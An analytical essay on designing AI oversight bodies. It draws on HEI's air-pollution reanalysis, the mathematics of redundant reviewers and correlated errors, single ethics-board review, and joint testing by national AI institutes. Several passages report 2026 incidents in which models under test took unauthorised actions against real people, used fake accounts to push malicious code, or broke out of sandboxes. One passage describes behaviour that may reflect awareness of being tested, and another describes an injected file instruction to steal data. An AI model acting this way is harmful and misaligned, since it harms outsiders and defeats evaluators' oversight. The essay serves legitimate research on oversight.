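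The EPA's head and the main industry sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) agree on the members of its board. The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. *HEI's Research and Review Processes* explains how the committees divide the work. The Research Committee chooses studies by competition and supervises them, and its involvement ends when the scientists submit their final report. The Review Committee, which had no part in choosing or supervising the study, then examines the report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. HEI publishes the report and commentary together, whether or not the sponsors like the findings.

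Sponsors of the Health Effects Institute (HEI) can suggest research priorities, but they do not select, supervise or evaluate studies. HEI's conflict-of-interest policy bars sponsors' employees from sitting on either committee. HEI also takes no position on policy, so that nobody can accuse it of designing later studies to support an earlier opinion.

This is good evidence that an industry can fund a research body without ruining it if the industry has no control over the work. It also shows that functions can be separate inside one organisation. But HEI's two main funders distrusted each other, so each had a reason to watch for favours to the other. An AI body may lack this advantage, because a government that wants its AI companies to win a race with China may not watch them as closely.

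### The Six Cities study

HEI faced a hard test in 1997. Researchers at Harvard had followed 8,111 adults in six American cities for 14 to 16 years, and found that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. The EPA relied partly on this study when it set new fine-particle limits, which would be expensive for industry. Critics in Congress and industry wanted the raw data, but the researchers had promised the participants confidentiality.

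Harvard asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis and offered full access to the data. The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes how HEI divided the work:

- An expert panel chose the analysts and supervised them. It excluded anyone who had worked on the original study, but included two scientists who had published criticisms of such research.
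- An advisory board commented on the plan. Its members included people from the EPA, the oil company Mobil and the car workers' union.
- A team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, chosen from 13 applicants, did the analysis.
- A special panel from the Review Committee, with some outside experts, judged the results.

The separation was incomplete because one member of the expert panel also belonged to HEI's Review Committee. The original researchers supplied data and answered questions but took no part in the new analysis. They could comment on the results, and HEI printed their comments in the same volume. Under a written agreement, the analysts worked in a secure computing facility and had to return or destroy the original data when they finished.

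Krewski's team first checked a sample of the records and repeated the original calculations. It found a few errors, none of which changed the result much. It estimated the risk of death in the most polluted city at 1.28 times that in the least polluted, compared with 1.26 in the original study. The results of a larger study by the American Cancer Society, which HEI examined at the same time, also held up.

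The team then tried other methods. When it allowed for falling pollution over the years, the link between particles and deaths in the Six Cities data weakened substantially but remained statistically significant. In the Cancer Society's data, sulphur dioxide accounted for part of the effect. So the reanalysis supported the main finding but showed where it was less certain. The original researchers might not have looked as hard for those weaknesses.

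The reanalysis made it much harder to argue that Harvard had miscalculated. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Groundbreaking air pollution study marks 30 years*, many later studies confirmed the findings, which led to stricter limits on pollution. This is Harvard's account of its own work, but the Canadian team had no such stake in the result.

Political trust was harder to win. In 2013 the House science committee subpoenaed the EPA for the underlying data, 13 years after HEI published its report. Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates* reports that critics in Congress and at the EPA attacked the study as "secret science". HEI's process had let independent experts see the data, but these critics wanted it made public. AI evaluators would have the same problem with test questions about weapons.

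### When the tester has to investigate itself

Unlike HEI's analysts, who were examining other people's work, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had to examine its own after the incident of July 2026, in which models under test took unauthorised actions against real people. Its security team noticed unusual data leaving the system on 28 July. The team running the evaluation began reviewing the activity within minutes, and AISI stopped the tests within an hour. Over the following days its staff checked all 122 runs.

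AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, acknowledged the institute's part in the incident. Some task instructions contained a mistake that led the model to believe it could succeed only by going outside the task. Nobody had built live monitoring for the test. AISI had also been slow to reconsider whether open internet access was still an acceptable risk with more capable models.

AISI paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and tightened its controls, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre, another British government body. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October. So the same institute ran the test, identified the causes, chose most of the remedies and decided when to start again.

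On 23 October the tester and the developer each published an assessment. AISI (2026) investigated how failures in the alignment of Claude Mythos 5 (how reliably the model acts as intended) had contributed to the incident. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) examined the nine runs in which the model had gone beyond the task. Two reviews were better than one, but both reviewers had something to lose, since AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

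XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reported that the two organisations also disagreed over whether newer models had behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested. Improved training would mean the danger is shrinking, whereas awareness would mean the tests have become less informative. A separate investigator with access to both organisations' records could at least have examined the question without a stake in the answer.

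AISI said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review, and that the two were still working out its scope. For a different group of incidents, Anthropic gave METR wide access for an initial eight weeks, including to employees, who could share confidential information. METR wants independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the most serious incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. But METR tests these companies' models and works with AISI, so it isn't a complete outsider.

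AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers for access to their models (The Indian Express, *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, 2026), so it might hesitate to criticise them harshly after an incident. An investigator with legal powers and no testing programme, like those who examine air accidents, would have less reason to hesitate.

The case does not show that AISI hid anything. AISI was well placed to act first because it had the logs and knew the system, and it stopped the tests quickly. An outside body could hardly have done the same. Under a sensible division of work, the tester would contain the incident and preserve the records, and someone else would then establish the causes.

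### Gaps and handovers

One objection to separate bodies is that every division of work creates a gap. They could repeat the mistake of the four imaginary committees, whose tasks did not match their access agreement.

Kalkar and colleagues' proposal avoids this gap by separating doing the work from judging it, whereas the four committees had divided the work among themselves. One evaluator, or the lead member of a consortium, writes a plan that covers both the tasks and the access, so it is responsible if they do not match. Other bodies choose the evaluator, pay it and check its work.

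Handovers are a more serious problem. The design has eight kinds of body, including the evaluators, standard-setters, arbitrators and those who certify individual staff. If a developer offers a model for 30 days before release, and bidding takes two weeks, an access dispute one week and the company's response another, only two days remain for testing. The fund could save time by assigning evaluators to developers a year in advance, but an evaluator who works with the same company for too long may grow sympathetic to it. Changing the assignments every year or two would limit that risk, though some knowledge would be lost.

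HEI's record suggests that careful separation is slow. Harvard made its request in April 1997, HEI chose the analysts in November, and the parties signed the data agreement the following March. The report came out in July 2000. Kalkar and colleagues put the average gap between a leading developer's models at about two months, so a developer could release about 19 models in the time the reanalysis took. HEI could take this long because its question about air pollution would still matter in 2000. A test of an AI model may be out of date within weeks, though an investigation into why a test went wrong can remain useful for longer. Full separation therefore suits investigations and reviews of methods better than pre-release checks.

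More bodies also mean more people with access to unreleased models, and so more opportunities for theft. Each body also needs staff, and Kalkar and colleagues warn that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the companies' own employees. If the standard-setter, the evaluator and the investigator all hire from the same circle of friends and former colleagues, they may be less independent than their formal separation suggests. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to the companies they assess, and from assessing any company in which they or close relatives own shares, but friendships and shared opinions are harder to regulate.

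The most important handover in this design is the last, when an evaluator gives its evidence to a regulator or court, which decides what to do about it. This protects evaluators from pressure over the decision, but it works only if somebody has the power to decide, and no American federal agency can yet keep a dangerous model off the market.

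## Whether several reviews catch more than one

The case for separate bodies, linked committees and outside audits assumes that one reviewer will catch what another has missed. If the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, each added reviewer makes it less likely that a fault is missed, but reviewers who share people, tests or information tend to miss the same faults.

### Landau's backups and Condorcet's jury

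The political scientist Martin Landau was once on an airliner that made an emergency landing with a faulty rudder. The pilot told him that other parts of the aircraft had made up for it. In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), Landau argued that governments need backups too, because several fallible agencies can together be more reliable than any one of them. He was responding to reformers who wanted to merge agencies with similar duties because they saw the overlap as waste.

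Suppose that three committees review a new AI model with a serious fault, and each has a 20% chance of missing it. These chances can be multiplied only if the committees fail independently, as Landau's argument requires, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the others. In that case, the chance that all three miss the fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a larger jury is more likely to reach the right verdict by majority vote if each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors' errors are independent. If each juror is right 80% of the time, a jury of three reaches the right verdict 89.6% of the time and a jury of nine 98%. Unlike Landau's backups, which need only one working part, Condorcet's jury needs most of its members to be right.

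Reviewers who work separately can still make the same mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that a secret ballot stops jurors from influencing one another's votes but doesn't make their errors independent. Jurors who never speak to each other can all believe the same lying witness. In such a case, each juror is more likely to be wrong than right, so enlarging the jury makes a wrong verdict more likely.

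### Faults that defeat every committee at once

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause defeats several safeguards together. For example, a flood that disables a power station's main pump may also disable the spare. The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model. *Beta Factor Model*, a guide from the software company PTC, says the model assumes that either a part fails alone or the common cause makes every part fail.

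Let *p* be the chance that a committee misses the fault, and let *b* be the share of those misses that strike all the committees at once. In the example *p* is 0.2. If *b* is 0.25, a common cause defeats all three committees with probability *bp* = 0.05. Otherwise each committee can still miss the fault for reasons of its own, with probability (1 − *b*)*p* = 0.15. The chance that all three miss it is therefore

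*bp* + (1 − *bp*)((1 − *b*)*p*)³ = 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.15³ ≈ 0.053.

The three committees miss about 5.3% of serious faults, more than six times the 0.8% that independent committees would miss. To match them, a single coordinator could miss no more than about 5%. That is still demanding if a typical committee misses 20%, but much easier than reaching 0.8%.

| Share of misses with a common cause (*b*) | Two committees all miss | Three committees all miss | Four committees all miss |
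|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| 0.10 | 5.2% | 2.6% | 2.1% |
| 0.25 | 7.1% | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.50 | 10.9% | 10.1% | 10.0% |

Adding a second committee helps a lot even when half of all misses have a common cause. After that, making the committees less alike usually helps more than adding another. When a quarter of misses have a common cause (*b* = 0.25), a fourth committee lowers the chance of a miss by only 0.3 percentage points, while cutting *b* to 0.10 halves that chance.

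The model is crude, since two of three committees may share a blind spot that the third lacks. But it quantifies the main weakness in Landau's argument.

### How committees come to share a blind spot

**Shared members** raise *b* because a scientist who carries a warning from one committee to another can also carry a mistake. If the only chemist on all three committees thinks a worrying result is harmless, all three will probably dismiss it. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, AI companies are discussing whether to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, in case they take trade secrets with them. Such a rule would reduce the number of shared mistakes, but it would also stop people from using at one company what they had learned at another.

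**Shared test sets** have a similar effect. Three committees that run the same tasks will all miss a danger that the tasks don't cover. The risk is serious because even good tests cover little. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make results meaningful outside the test's settings. A group may want some tasks that everyone runs, for comparison, and others that each evaluator keeps to itself.

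**Shared briefings** can mislead several reviewers at once. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, would assess its models and safeguards. Mother Jones reported in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI will select the employees Apollo can interview, and that Transluce can see only the models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved. The magazine's publisher has sued OpenAI, but the terms for Apollo come from Apollo's own announcement. If the approved employees don't know about a problem, more than one assessor may miss it.

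Dietrich and List show in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that as the jury grows, the chance of a correct verdict approaches, but does not exceed, the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If a company's briefing is misleading 5% of the time, adding more assessors who rely on it alone will not bring their error rate below about 5%.

A shared supplier caused a common-cause failure in 2026. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reported that a misconfiguration at the testing company Irregular affected OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) later linked to a report that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May during another of Irregular's tests. In one scenario, Irregular had invented a company name that happened to match a real web domain. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*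 states that several customers' models were involved in that incident.

Anthropic and Irregular could each have found that Anthropic's model had internet access during testing, but neither did for about three months. The two companies had misunderstood each other and relied on the same wrong assumption, so Anthropic's instructions told the model that it had no access. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the earliest incidents dated from April, and neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic went through 141,006 test runs in July. Anthropic did this review because OpenAI had just disclosed a different kind of breakout.

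### The price in false alarms

Committees also object to some safe models. Suppose each of the three objects to 10% of them, independently of the others, and any objection blocks the release. All three will clear a safe model with probability 0.9³ = 0.729, so they will block about 27% of safe models. A developer whose safe models are blocked this often will press to weaken or abolish the committees.

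Majority voting reduces false alarms. When two of the three committees must object to block a model, the group blocks a safe one only 2.8% of the time. But a faulty model gets through if at least two committees miss the fault, so its chance of getting through is 10.4%, compared with 0.8% when one objection is enough.

If 100 models come up for review and ten have a serious fault, a group in which any committee can block a release will block about 24 safe models and almost never release a faulty one. Under majority voting, the group will block two or three safe models and release one faulty one. Letting any committee block a release therefore prevents about one faulty release but causes roughly 22 more needless delays. Those delays are probably worth it if the fault could help someone make a biological weapon, but they aren't if it makes a chatbot give bad cooking advice.

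Common causes weaken the case for the veto. With *b* at 0.25, the committees miss 5.3% of faults when any one of them can block a release, and 10.8% under majority voting. The veto now roughly halves the number of missed faults, whereas before it nearly eliminated them. If false alarms are still independent, the group blocks as many safe models as before.

A group could let any committee that objects order further tests, but require a majority to block the release. Developers would then face a short delay for most false alarms, as long as the further tests improved on the original ones instead of just repeating them.

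### When more reviewers make things worse

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, all of which apply to committees.

Adding guards at a nuclear facility can lead to common-mode error, Sagan's term for a common-cause failure. Each new guard might secretly be working for the attackers, and one such insider can defeat all the other guards. An AI committee with access to unreleased models faces the same risk, because each added member could be a spy.

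Another problem is shirking, where people make less effort because they expect somebody else to do the work. In 1994 two American fighter pilots shot down two helicopters from their own side over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The second pilot was supposed to confirm what the first had seen. According to *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004), he couldn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

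Suppose that shirking doubles each committee's chance of missing the fault, from 0.2 to 0.4. Even if the committees are independent, all three now miss it 6.4% of the time, eight times as often as before. With *b* at 0.25, they all miss it 12.4% of the time, which is still better than one diligent committee that misses 20%. At that value of *b*, each of the three would have to miss about 55% of faults before the group did worse than the single committee. But a committee that knows nobody will check its work may take more care. If it missed only 10%, it would do better than the three committees that together miss 12.4%.

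Sagan had to assume how much each extra guard weakens the others, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. In his model a lone guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. If any one guard can stop an attack, the force is most effective with two guards, at 84%, and useless with six. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) makes a small change to the model, so that each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness to 85% of its previous level. The force then peaks at about 92% with five guards and never collapses. If each extra guard reduces the others' effectiveness by only 5%, the force soon approaches 100%.

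Bunn also gave reasons why extra people might improve each other's work. Guards may run away if they feel hopelessly outnumbered, but would stand and fight as part of a larger force. A larger force can also require two people to be present for any critical task, which makes it harder for an insider to act alone. Bunn concluded that no public data showed how strong any of these effects were. An AI evaluator may likewise be braver about criticising a powerful company if others are examining the same model.

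Sagan's remaining problem is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take bigger risks. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger*'s last launch, in January 1986, managers at the company that made its booster rockets argued that if the cold stopped the first rubber seal in a joint from working, the second would seal it. Both seals failed, and seven astronauts died. The backup had made a cold launch seem acceptable, although the cold affected both seals.

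An AI company might cut its own testing because it knows that three committees will check its models later. If 5 in 100 of its models have a serious fault and a single committee misses a fifth of those, one faulty model gets through. Three committees might together miss only 5.3% of faulty models, but if less testing by the company raised the number of faulty models to 20 in 100, about one would still get through and the public would be no safer.

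### What studies of votes and expert reviewers have found

A group of reviewers can still be useful when their judgements are somewhat correlated. In *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes* (1992), Krishna Ladha proved that a majority can do better than its average member if the average correlation between votes is low enough. He saw this as an argument for free speech, since people who hear different views are less likely to make the same mistakes. But Kaniovski (2008) found that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it worse until it reaches a certain size, after which adding members helps. Going from three committees to five may therefore not improve review.

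Studies of scientific reviewers show roughly how high *p* can be. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) inserted nine major errors into each of several medical papers and sent them to 607 reviewers for the *British Medical Journal*. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, a miss rate of about 71%. They did not all miss the same errors, but some errors were much easier to spot than others. Over 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper noticed its biased method of assigning patients to treatments.

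Even committees whose members have never met tend to miss the same faults, because some faults are harder to find than others. Suppose that each committee misses 5% of easy faults and 35% of hard ones, and that half of all faults are hard. Each committee still misses 20% of faults on average, but the chance that three separate committees all miss a fault is now 2.2%, nearly three times the original 0.8%. Almost all the faults that the three committees miss are hard ones. These may well be the most important, because the developer will already have found many of the easy ones.

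At the other extreme, two groups of experts can disagree so often that their decisions seem partly random. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a large AI conference, had two separate committees review about a tenth of the papers. The committees reached different decisions on 23% of them, and the organisers estimated that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if they had run the process again. This means a second committee adds something new, but it doesn't show which committee was right, because a paper's quality, unlike a planted error, has no agreed answer.

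### AI models as judges

The best recent measurements of shared mistakes come from AI models that judge text. Researchers often use several models to mark the same answers and go with the majority. They measure how far two judges' mistakes coincide with a correlation, written ρ, which is 0 if the mistakes are unrelated and 1 if the judges always err together. A panel of *n* judges then carries about as much information as

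*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between pairs of judges was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. On two other sets of questions, the best model was more accurate than the panel. Better ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared mistakes.

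Human judges did better on the same measure, with between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. The comparison slightly favours them, because a human majority also determined the correct answers. Kohli also cites a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues of more than 350 models, which agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

More accurate models still tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, three leading models from different companies. Each picked the better of two answers 91–93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a set of safety questions, their majority vote was right 68% of the time, below their average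 individual score of 71%.

In the three-committee example, a *b* of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22, close to the 0.21 that Hossain and colleagues found among ten judges built from smaller, open models. A correlation of 0.56 would mean a *b* of about 0.58, and all three committees would miss the fault nearly 12% of the time. Committees of people may be less alike than AI models, so this is only an illustration.

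Adding weaker but different judges can help. The errors of leading models and smaller open ones correlated at only 0.07. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to six leading ones, the panel went from being worth 1.9 independent judges to 3.8, and its accuracy on the safety questions rose from 67% to 71%. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 judge set-ups to check labels for online shopping, found that they were worth only 2.6 independent votes but together still beat each individual judge. Using a different model family added more than giving the same model a new prompt. By analogy, an oversight group with three similar laboratories might gain more from a small team with unusual methods than from a fourth laboratory.

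AI judges also affect oversight directly, because human reviewers increasingly rely on them. The outside researchers who examined OpenAI's intrusion into Hugging Face had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones quotes their warning that these agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". If three committees use the same model to read the logs, they may miss the same problems even if they have no members in common.

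### What nobody has measured

No AI oversight body has published its *p*, the share of serious faults it misses, or the share of safe models it wrongly objects to. Nobody has measured *b* for two or more such bodies, and nobody knows how much less carefully an evaluator works when others will test the same model, or how much developers cut their own checks in response. The figures in the three-committee example are therefore guesses, and different guesses would lead to different choices of design.

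Evaluators can't calculate these rates from ordinary reviews because nobody has a complete list of a model's faults to check their findings against. Even a measured correlation can mislead. In one of Hossain and colleagues' experiments, the judges appeared to become more independent while their majority decisions became less reliable, because a subgroup was failing together.

For nuclear guards, Bunn suggested using the mock attacks that American sites already had to undergo. An AI equivalent would be to plant known faults in some models, mix those models with sound ones and give them all to several evaluators who don't compare notes. If three independent committees each missed 20% of 100 planted faults, about one fault would get past all three, compared with about five if the committees had a *b* of 0.25. This would be expensive, since each fault would have to be realistic and different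 from the rest. The guards knew when a mock attack was coming, but the evaluators would have to be kept from knowing which reviews were tests, or they would try harder than usual.

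## Whether one coordinator makes joint work faster and more consistent

A single coordinator can be worth having even if it catches no more faults than several committees, because it may save time or make results easier to compare. American medical research provides evidence on time, since a single ethics review has replaced many reviews of the same study. The evidence on consistency comes from a network of government AI institutes that have tried to test the same models in the same way.

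### One ethics board instead of thirty

An institutional review board (IRB) checks that researchers treat study participants ethically. American hospitals traditionally had their own boards, so a trial at 30 hospitals could need 30 approvals, and each board could ask for different changes.

Lee Green and colleagues (2006) describe seeking approval for one observational study at 43 Department of Veterans Affairs clinics. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too risky. Staff spent about 4,680 hours over 19 months on the approvals. *The IRB Reliance Exchange (IREx)* also cites findings that duplicate reviews may make a study less likely to meet ethical standards.

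The National Institutes of Health (NIH) required a single ethics board to review most of the multi-site studies it funds from 25 January 2018. The revised Common Rule, which governs research that federal agencies conduct or support, extended this requirement beyond the NIH from 20 January 2020. The Food and Drug Administration had long allowed hospitals in a multi-site study to rely on one board, and in September 2022 it proposed making this compulsory for most of the trials it regulates.

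Suppose a university runs a trial of a heart drug at 30 hospitals. Its board becomes the **board of record**, which reviews the trial for all of them. The hospitals sign a **reliance agreement** to accept the board's decisions and settle who does what, such as who reports patient injuries. Each hospital then tells the board about its **local context**, such as state law on consent, the languages its patients speak and any shares its doctors own in the drug company. The board approves the trial once and adjusts the consent forms for hospitals that need changes. A hospital can still decline to take part, and it remains responsible for how its staff treat patients.

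Reliance agreements became a burden themselves. According to *The SMART IRB platform*, hospitals had to work with many agreements on different terms, each of which needed legal approval. NIH paid for a standard agreement that any institution could join, and *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research* reports that more than 1,080 had signed by March 2023. Staff still have to request, track and document the arrangement for each study, so new paperwork has replaced some of the old.

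### How much time and money a single board saves

NIH imposed its rule before anyone had much evidence of its effects. *Resources to assist in the transition to a single IRB model*, from 2019, noted that published data on the change were limited. The best early evidence came from the National Cancer Institute, which had set up a central board for large cancer trials in 2001. Todd Wagner and colleagues (2010) surveyed staff at hospitals that used this board and at hospitals that used their own. Reviews at hospitals using the central board were about 34 days faster and took research staff about six fewer hours.

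The central board saved $717 per initial review but cost about $161,000 a month to run, about $55,000 more than it saved overall. On the $717 saving alone, it would have needed about 225 initial reviews a month to cover its costs. Wagner and colleagues thought the savings would be larger if hospitals used the board as intended. They did not compare the quality of the reviews, because no standard definition of quality exists. Hospitals chose whether to join, so those that joined may have differed in other ways from those that did not.

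A central office for AI testing would spread its costs over far fewer reviews, since only a few companies release frontier models. But each test is much more expensive than an ethics review, so avoiding one duplicate could save a lot of money.

How much time a single coordinator could save also depends on where the delay arises. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* followed a study at 14 sites with separate boards. On average, a site took 45.1 days to submit its application, 14.3 days to get approval and another 29.9 days to start, so the boards' review took only about 16% of the time. A single board might also shorten the preparation, because researchers would write one main application, but it could not train the staff at each site. The 14 boards also reached similar decisions, partly because the study's organisers had given every site the same materials. Good shared documents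 therefore provided much of the consistency that people hope to get from a single board.

Separate boards are a bigger problem when some are much slower than others. *Ethical Considerations Related to Return of Results from Genomic Medicine Projects* describes a network of genomics projects in which approval took between 11 and 90 business days, with a median of 32. If all the sites had needed approval before any could start, they would have waited almost three times the median. But the sites' projects differed in size, so the boards were not the only reason for the spread. The 11 days for the fastest approval also do not include several years of earlier discussions that involved the board's leaders.

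If an AI developer takes two months to agree on access and the evaluators then need a week to approve a test plan, merging the evaluators' approvals will save a few days at most. A coordinator would save much more time by negotiating access once for all the evaluators.

### Three institutes, one model and different scores

Governments set up the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. It now has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that in late 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as its coordinator. By then it had run three joint exercises, meant more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models.

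The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first exercise, in October and November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on public sets of questions and met weekly to compare their methods. On primary-school maths problems, the model's first score in Singapore's tests was 89.9%, compared with 94.8% in Britain's and 96.4% in the United States'. All three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step.

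The institutes shared their code and read the model's answers together. They found that their software picked out final answers differently and set different limits on response length. After they corrected these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

This supports using a common method, since small technical choices had moved a score by more than six percentage points. It also supports separate testing, because the three institutes noticed the problem by doing the same work separately and comparing their results. If Singapore had run the test for everyone, nobody would have had much reason to question the 89.9% figure.

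A second gap came from differences in prompting, not from a mistake. On a reading comprehension test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 73.3 out of 100 for Britain, 77.5 for Singapore and 82.7 for the United States. Britain and Singapore gave the model basic instructions, while the Americans asked it to reason step by step and spent longer improving their prompt. Choosing one score as the official result would have lost useful information, because the American score was a better guide to what the model could do with help and the British score to what it did with little help.

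### Ten languages and one set of instructions

The second exercise, in February 2025, had a stronger coordinator. Singapore led the language tests with Japan, while Britain led a separate part on cybersecurity, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, would help with requests involving crimes, privacy violations and similar harms in ten languages.

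Singapore ran all ten sets of tests on its own platform, wrote the guide for human markers and supplied the software that calculated the results. A third AI model marked every answer, and people from the institutes checked its marks. Japan and Australia also ran their own tests in Japanese and Mandarin. The central set-up spared the other institutes from building their own systems and gave all ten languages the same settings.

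But the same prompt could test different things in different countries and languages. One prompt tested whether a model would help to infringe the copyright in T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. Canada's markers pointed out that the copyright had expired there in 2016, so a helpful answer broke no Canadian law. In Malay, a request to "forge" someone's handwriting became a request to "copy" it, which sounds more innocent.

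The AI marker was also less reliable in some languages. It disagreed with people on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones, and on more than 5% in six of the ten languages. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful advice. Human markers also disagreed with each other. When a model gave similar advice in English and French on defeating copyright protection, the English marker found it too vague to be useful and the French marker did not.

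Japan's team also noticed that the people checking the answers could see which model had written each one and what the AI marker had decided, which might have influenced them. For the next exercise, Singapore kept the AI marks off the main marking sheet. The members who used the coordinator's method were able to improve it only because they had a chance to criticise it.

### Testing agents together

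In July 2025 the network tested AI agents. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*, call it the network's largest exercise to date. Singapore led tests of fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages, with 156 tasks per language. Britain led the cybersecurity tests.

Two AI models marked the agents' behaviour in Singapore's part, and they disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the marker and the language. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The shared pass rate could also mislead. In some tasks, the agent read a file containing a hidden instruction to steal data, and it passed if the theft didn't happen. Canada's institute found that one agent did better on these tasks in Farsi than in English. It suspected that this was because the agent was worse at following Farsi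 instructions, not because it was safer. If so, the agent could become more dangerous as its Farsi improved.

France tried different instructions for the AI marker, which might help. The standard instructions asked the marker to identify the type of task, which the organisers already knew. France removed that question and added one about whether the agent's tools had failed, which would help to separate a refusal from a breakdown. France tested its version on another model only as a proof of concept, but a coordinator that insisted on one set of instructions would have prevented that test.

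In the cybersecurity part, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office first ran two sets of hacking puzzles with the same settings: ten attempts at each puzzle, the same tools and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each institute then changed one setting at a time, as planned.

Most of the changes made little difference. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. More randomness in the answers clearly hurt one of the two models but not the other, so a single setting for both would have put one at a disadvantage. The choice of puzzles mattered most. With standard prompts, the models solved more than half of the easier set and about a tenth of the harder one.

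The shared baseline also contained faults. One puzzle referred to a file by the wrong name, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A search for error messages suggested that faults in the test environment had affected 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's, though some of those attempts might have failed anyway. Institutes that all use the same faulty puzzles will make correlated errors.

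These exercises show that a coordinator can organise testing on a scale that few institutes could manage alone, but not that having one makes the work faster, because nobody ran the same exercise without a coordinator.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Joint work also gives some members more control than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes **design authority**, which is control over what to test and how to score it, from **infrastructure authority**, which is control over the computers, data, money and model access that a test needs. An institute with only design authority can write an excellent test but still be unable to run it unless somebody else agrees.

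Design authority has two levels: setting the framework, which means deciding what counts as harm and how to measure it, and contributing content, which means writing or translating tasks within someone else's framework. A member who only contributes content can do a lot of design work and still have little say over the result.

Adan and colleagues coded what each institute did in each of the three exercises. This gave them 29 records, because the United States did not take part in the last exercise. The table counts only the exercises in which an institute had a recorded role.

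| Institute | Led or designed new parts | Ran models | Led the exercise or a part of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore and Britain (each) | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| United States and Japan (each) | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Australia | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | None |
| France | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| South Korea | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 | None |
| Kenya | 1 of 2 | None | None |
| EU AI Office | None | 1 of 2 | None |
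| Canada | None | None | None |

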